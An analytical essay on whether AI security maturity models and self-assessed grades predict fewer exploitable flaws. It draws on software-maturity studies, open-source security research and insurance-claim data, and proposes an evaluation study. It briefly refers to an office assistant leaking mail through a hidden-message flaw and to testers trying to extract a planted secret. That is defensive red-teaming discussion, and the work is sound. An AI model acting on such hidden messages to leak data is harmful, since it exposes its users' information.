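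Each company received two scores from 0 to 100. The organisational score covers areas such as governance, risk processes and training, and the operational score covers specific measures against the risks the company faces. About 9% of companies reached the top organisational level, but only 0.8% reached the top operational level, and none reached both. The average operational score was around 35, and 7% of companies scored zero.

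Part of the gap between the organisational and operational scores comes from the scoring method, so the gap is weaker evidence than it seems that companies write policies and don't carry them out. A company gets partial credit on the organisational side, such as 50 points for a risk process that it is still rolling out. On the operational side, a measure earns 100 points if it is fully in operation and nothing otherwise. A company halfway through both kinds of work could score 50 for organisation and 0 for operations.

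The operational score also depends on which risks a company recognises, because the survey asked only about measures against risks that the respondent had called relevant. Only 47% selected security risks, and the others could skip the measures listed under that heading without losing points. The paper found that companies that named more risks tended to have lower operational scores. It suggests that more risks make mitigation harder, but the scoring rule may also lower these companies' scores.

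The organisational score is a particularly poor measure of vulnerability management, because it averages eight equally weighted components and only Level 5 of one of them, cybersecurity, calls for any. A company with no AI vulnerability management could reach Level 4 for cybersecurity and Level 5 for everything else, which would average 96.9, well inside the top level. Even a zero for cybersecurity would leave the average at 87.5, exactly on the border of the top level.

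### Whether the practices cover the systems that matter

A company that reports honestly can still get a high grade for practices that don't cover its weakest system, which may be an AI tool it never authorised. BetaNews' *Organizations struggle to manage shadow AI* reports a Cato Networks survey of 600 IT leaders, in which 61% had found unauthorised AI tools but only 26% had a way to monitor AI use.

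Some systems outside an assessment are easy to attack. Cycode cites RedAccess researchers who found about 380,000 publicly reachable applications on platforms where people describe a program and AI writes it. About 5,000 were leaking medical, financial or corporate data, which is little more than 1%, but an attacker can search for them specifically. People outside the security and development teams built many of these applications, so a company's usual assessment would miss them.

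A company may also leave out work it considers somebody else's. In the 2024 survey, 88% of companies thought developers of foundation models, not users, were responsible for mitigating the risks of generative AI. A deployer with this view might do nothing about the office assistant's permission to send mail, even though the developer can't change that permission.

Gaps in coverage matter more when attackers look for them. Suppose a company's practices cover 90% of its AI systems and halve the number of successful attacks on those systems. If attackers spread their efforts evenly across all systems, successful attacks on the company fall by 45%. If half of all attacks go to the uncovered 10%, successful attacks fall by only 25%.

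### Process maturity and software defects

The best evidence that a higher maturity level leads to a better product comes from conventional software, not AI. It covers the old Capability Maturity Model and ordinary programming errors.

*Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) compared 30 software products from a large IT company. Products from more mature processes were of higher quality. Following these processes took extra effort, but having fewer errors to correct saved more, so overall the products took less work and were developed faster.

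If a mature process removes only the easy errors, a high-quality product could still contain the worst ones. Something like this happened at Hewlett-Packard, which after nine years of an improvement programme had cut its defect density sixfold but its critical and serious defects only 2.5-fold.

In *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011) recount that example and then study the question with much better data. They analysed 7,545 defects from twenty years of work on one inventory management system with 7.7 million lines of code. During that time the developer rose from Level 1 to Level 5. Outside teams appraised the developer's level, and both the developer and the customer checked how severe each defect was.

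At higher levels, a smaller share of defects was severe. For defects that testers found before release, each additional level lowered the chance that a defect was severe by about 2.7 percentage points, from an average of 58%. For defects that users found after release, the coefficient implies a drop of roughly 14 points per level, from an average of 61%. Both estimates account for each project's size, complexity and clarity of requirements.

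The study is unusually careful, but it follows only one organisation. That organisation's maturity level mostly rose over time, but its programmers presumably also gained experience and better tools, so the effects are hard to separate. Severe defects are also not always exploitable. A defect that crashes a program every day is severe but may be of no use to an attacker. The office assistant, by contrast, leaks mail with no visible sign of failure.

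Harter and colleagues also found that maturity helped less when requirements were ambiguous, unclear or incomplete. This is a reason for caution about AI, because developers often can't specify in advance how a language model should treat every possible message.

### Security practices and known vulnerabilities

Studies of open-source software are more relevant because they count vulnerabilities. Two of them reached opposite results using Scorecard, a tool that checks a project's public repository for practices such as code review and calculates an overall score from 0 to 10.

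*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,422 JavaScript and Python packages. Packages had about half a reported vulnerability more for each additional point in their security practices score, although the score explained only about 4% of the variation. Zahan and colleagues suggest that popularity may be responsible, since the packages averaged 72 million downloads and a package with more users has more people who might find a flaw. Every package in the sample had at least one reported vulnerability, so the study could not compare them with packages that had none.

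In *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, Zahan and Williams (2025) studied 146,951 JavaScript packages, matching high-scoring packages with low-scoring ones of similar age, size, popularity and other characteristics. Higher scores were associated with fewer open vulnerabilities. The size of the effect is hard to interpret because they treat a coefficient from a logarithmic model as a number of vulnerabilities.

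The results for repair times were mixed. In a regression, packages with higher scores replaced vulnerable components sooner, but in the paired comparison they took about 75 days longer on average. High scores were associated with faster repairs in larger, newer projects with many contributors and with slower repairs in smaller, older ones. Zahan and Williams suggest that the practices may be a burden for a small team. They had repair times for only 15% of the packages.

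The overall score appears to include a check for open vulnerabilities, so it partly measures the outcome it is supposed to predict. This overlap doesn't fully explain the finding, because most of the individual practices were also associated with fewer vulnerabilities. One was having a licence file, which can't remove a vulnerability, so careful maintainers probably both add licences and keep vulnerabilities down. Code review was associated with more known vulnerabilities, perhaps because reviewers find flaws that others miss.

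The second study is more convincing than the first, but its data come from a single point in time. It therefore can't establish whether the practices reduced vulnerabilities or whether well-run projects tend to have both more of these practices and fewer vulnerabilities.

### Security controls and breaches

One study applied the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme to four hypothetical firms and found that it at least partly mitigated 98.5% of the vulnerabilities affecting them. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) explains why the real figure is likely to be much lower. The study assumed that firms install patches promptly, and it picked vulnerabilities at random, while real attackers choose the ones that suit them.

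The paper therefore reviews 18 studies of real organisations, eleven from industry and seven from universities. They link security controls in conventional IT to outcomes such as insurance claims, ransomware and infected devices. Reducing the attack surface, meaning the parts of a system that an attacker can reach, had the strongest connection with fewer incidents, and fast patching came second. Insurers and brokers supplied some of the most specific figures:

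| Practice or condition | Difference in the likelihood of an insurance claim |
|---|---|
| Hardening systems, for example by enforcing secure settings | 5.58 times lower |
| Controlling privileged access | 2.92 times lower |
| Multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a phone app | 1.44 times lower |
| Running software that its supplier no longer supports | 3.69 times higher |
| Leaving one critical vulnerability unresolved | 33% higher |

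The first three figures come from the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. Its *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched companies' answers to a detailed self-assessment with their insurance claims. The answers came from customers in the US and Canada, according to Computer Weekly. In a 2025 follow-up, Marsh McLennan found that organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event.

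These results are mildly encouraging for self-assessment, because entirely made-up answers would not have predicted claims. But a company applying for insurance could lose its cover by giving a false answer, so it has more reason to be accurate than one filling in a free online questionnaire.

A Microsoft study found that multi-factor authentication cut the risk of account compromise by 99%, yet it was the least effective of eleven controls in Marsh McLennan's data on whole organisations. One explanation is that companies introduce it inconsistently. The review concludes that how well a company implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. This supports the basic idea of a maturity model, provided the levels measure how well people do the work. Asking only whether a company has a red team would be much less useful.

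Ratings can also predict breaches. In a study by the rating company BitSight and Marsh, BitSight's overall score was the best predictor of claims, followed by the speed of patching. BitSight sells these ratings, so it has an interest in the result. In a study of web hosting providers, the number of addresses and domains a provider managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and dozens of security indicators together explained only another 3%.

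Few of the studies could show that a control caused the improvement. Ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom less often than those without it (69% against 81%), although this control does not help restore lost files. They probably had better backups and were better prepared overall. Differences between organisations can also hide a control's benefit. Financial firms, for example, have many incidents despite good controls because attackers target them more.

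None of these studies graded organisations on an AI maturity model and then counted the flaws or incidents in their AI systems. SANS and the Cloud Security Alliance published their models only in May 2026, so researchers have had little time to do this. Until somebody does, the case for AI maturity levels depends on an analogy with conventional IT.

The analogy works better for some practices than others. Removing the office assistant's permission to send mail reduces its attack surface, and there is good reason to think this helps. Fast patching is harder to apply because the company may have no patch to install. A maturity level based mostly on limiting what AI systems can access therefore has better support than one based on closing tickets quickly.

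### Whether the reduction lasts

An organisation's level can go down. In the 2011 study, the developer had reached Level 3 after twelve years, but it dropped to Level 2 in the thirteenth and recovered a year later. For most of that period, assessments took place only about every two years, so a customer could have relied on an outdated level for some time.

The benefit can also shrink while the organisation's practices stay the same, because models change and attackers learn. Suppose a company's practices halve the number of exploitable flaws on the day of the assessment, and half of the remaining benefit disappears every six months. After a year, the reduction is only 12.5%. Nobody has measured the real rate of decay for AI systems. The review of 18 studies excluded anything from before 2017 on the grounds that threats such as ransomware had changed too much, which gives some idea of how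 quickly evidence ages in conventional security.

Cycode suggests separating a company's maturity level from the evidence behind it. The company could calculate its level once a year but update its inventory and test results continuously. A customer could then ask for the latest test of the office assistant, which would be more useful than last year's level.

### Objections to maturity grades

A score can lose its value when people try to raise it. After reading that packages with a licence have fewer vulnerabilities, a manager could add a licence file to every project without making any safer. Cycode describes a related problem where a steering committee forgets the publishers' advice against aiming for Level 5 and makes it the goal for everything. A company can limit this by setting targets for results, such as how often outside testers extract mail from the assistant, and using the level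 only to plan the work. People can game those targets too, but less easily if the testers choose their own methods.

Critics also complain that publishers profit from maturity models. Cycode quotes Rock Lambros, who is "allergic to maturity models that exist to sell the next assessment", and calls this reaction healthy but mostly wrong. The Alliance's advice to stay below Level 5 in most categories supports Cycode's view, since a publisher interested only in selling assessments would be unlikely to discourage customers from seeking higher levels. Commercial interests are still a good reason to want independent evidence. Cycode also has a commercial interest, because it recommends grading companies on records that its products generate.

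Critics also object that maturity levels reward organisations for having documents. Surveys give this objection some support. In ManageEngine's survey, 91% of organisations claimed to have AI policies, but in KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025), only 41% of employees reported that their organisation has a policy on generative AI. The samples differ, but a policy won't stop employees from connecting an AI agent to their email if they don't know the policy exists.

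Assessors still need documents, because without records they have only people's word, but it is better to ask for records that the work itself produces. For example, Cycode would compare a company's list of flaws ranked by severity with its list ranked by exploitability. If the two are identical, the company probably isn't ranking by exploitability, even if its policy requires it to. For the office assistant, the hidden-message flaw and the connector flaw should swap places between the two lists.

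The most serious objection is that often nobody checks the level an organisation claims. In *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, Saleme imagines two organisations that OWASP's grid for AI agents places at the same governance level, even though one graded itself after an internal exercise, while independent testers examined the other and published evidence that anyone can reproduce.

Saleme proposes recording the type of evidence as a third dimension, using five classes borrowed from an evaluation of payment systems for agents. The classes range from reading documentation to repeating attacks and checking the results against controls. Each class limits what an organisation may claim. If testers only see the office assistant accept or refuse a request, they can't claim that the mail server would have blocked the message without checking whether anything left the company.

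Independently testing every answer would make grades much easier to interpret, but few small companies could afford it. Cycode's cheaper rule is to name, for each claim, a record that proves it and a person who can produce that record within one business day, and to leave the answer blank if no such record exists. A customer would still have to trust the company not to fake the record, but an honest company would at least discover which of its answers it can't support.

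### Uses that don't depend on prediction

A maturity model can be useful even if its levels don't predict how many exploitable vulnerabilities a company's AI systems have. A security manager can use it to notice that nobody tests AI systems after an update, and add that testing to next year's plan. The finance department can use it to see what the money is for. The security and legal teams can use its definitions to agree on what they mean by an approved AI system.

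These uses assume only that the individual practices are worth doing, which is a weaker assumption. The company has good reason to retest the office assistant after an update even if companies at Level 4 have no fewer flaws than those at Level 3. The company may even be better off without an overall score, because managers would then argue about which practice to improve rather than about the score.

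An organisation can also choose practices based on evidence that they work. CACR's *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls* describes how researchers at Indiana University did this for the state's programme of local government assessments. They looked for systematic studies of what works and built the assessment around a standard that local governments could realistically meet, instead of adopting an entire catalogue. Less evidence is available for AI, but a short list of well-supported practices would be easier to test than a model with a hundred objectives.

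### A study that could test the inference

A customer reading such a study wants to know whether companies at higher levels have fewer exploitable flaws, whatever the reason, while a manager wants to know whether raising their own company's level would reduce its flaws. A licence file, for example, may help the customer recognise a careful project, but adding one would not reduce the project's flaws.

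To answer the customer's question, researchers could have outside assessors grade a few hundred companies on the same model and then follow them for a year. They should not use the number of flaws that the companies report as the outcome, since better detection raises it. In the Purple Book survey, 83% of all respondents said their tools effectively detect flaws in AI-written code, compared with 92% of those who had confirmed such flaws in live systems. The second group may have confirmed flaws because their tools were better at finding them.

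Researchers could compare companies more fairly by measuring what independent testers can achieve. The testers would not know a company's maturity level and would spend a fixed amount of time on a random sample of its AI systems, including any that the researchers found outside its inventory. For an assistant that handles mail, the researchers could plant a harmless secret in a test mailbox and record whether the testers extract it. Repeating the tests after six and twelve months would show how long any difference between levels lasts.

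For the manager's question, the researchers could recruit companies at low levels and choose half of them at random to receive help with improving. The rest would receive the same help a year later. If the testers succeed less often against the first half, the help probably made the difference. The main sources of error, and ways to deal with them, would be:

| Possible error | How it could mislead | Remedy |
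|---|---|---|
| Better detection | Mature companies report more flaws | Count what outside testers achieve |
| Size and exposure | Large companies have more systems and attract more attackers | Compare companies with similar numbers and kinds of AI systems |
| Money and skilled staff | Both can raise the level and reduce flaws by other means | Assign the help at random |
| A shared supplier | One update can change the results of every company with the same product | Record products and model versions, and analyse customers of the same product together |
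| Preparation for the test | Companies strengthen only what they expect testers to attack | Choose the systems and dates without notice, within agreed rules |

The study would have to be fairly large. If testers succeed against 40% of companies that get no help, the researchers would need about 150 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 25%, at the usual 5% significance level. If they counted real incidents instead, and help reduced the yearly rate from 5% to 4%, they would need about 6,700 in each group.

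Few research teams could recruit that many companies, but insurers already have large numbers of customers. Insurers could add a few questions about AI to the self-assessments they collect and compare the answers with later claims, as Marsh McLennan has done for conventional controls. This would be cheap, although claims wouldn't include flaws that nobody has exploited yet.

Researchers should also compare the maturity level with a much simpler measure, since hosting providers' size alone explained most of the abuse of their networks. For AI, an obvious one is the number of agents that read text from strangers and can send data out of the company. If that number predicts the testers' success as well as the maturity level does, a customer might learn more by asking for the number than for the level.
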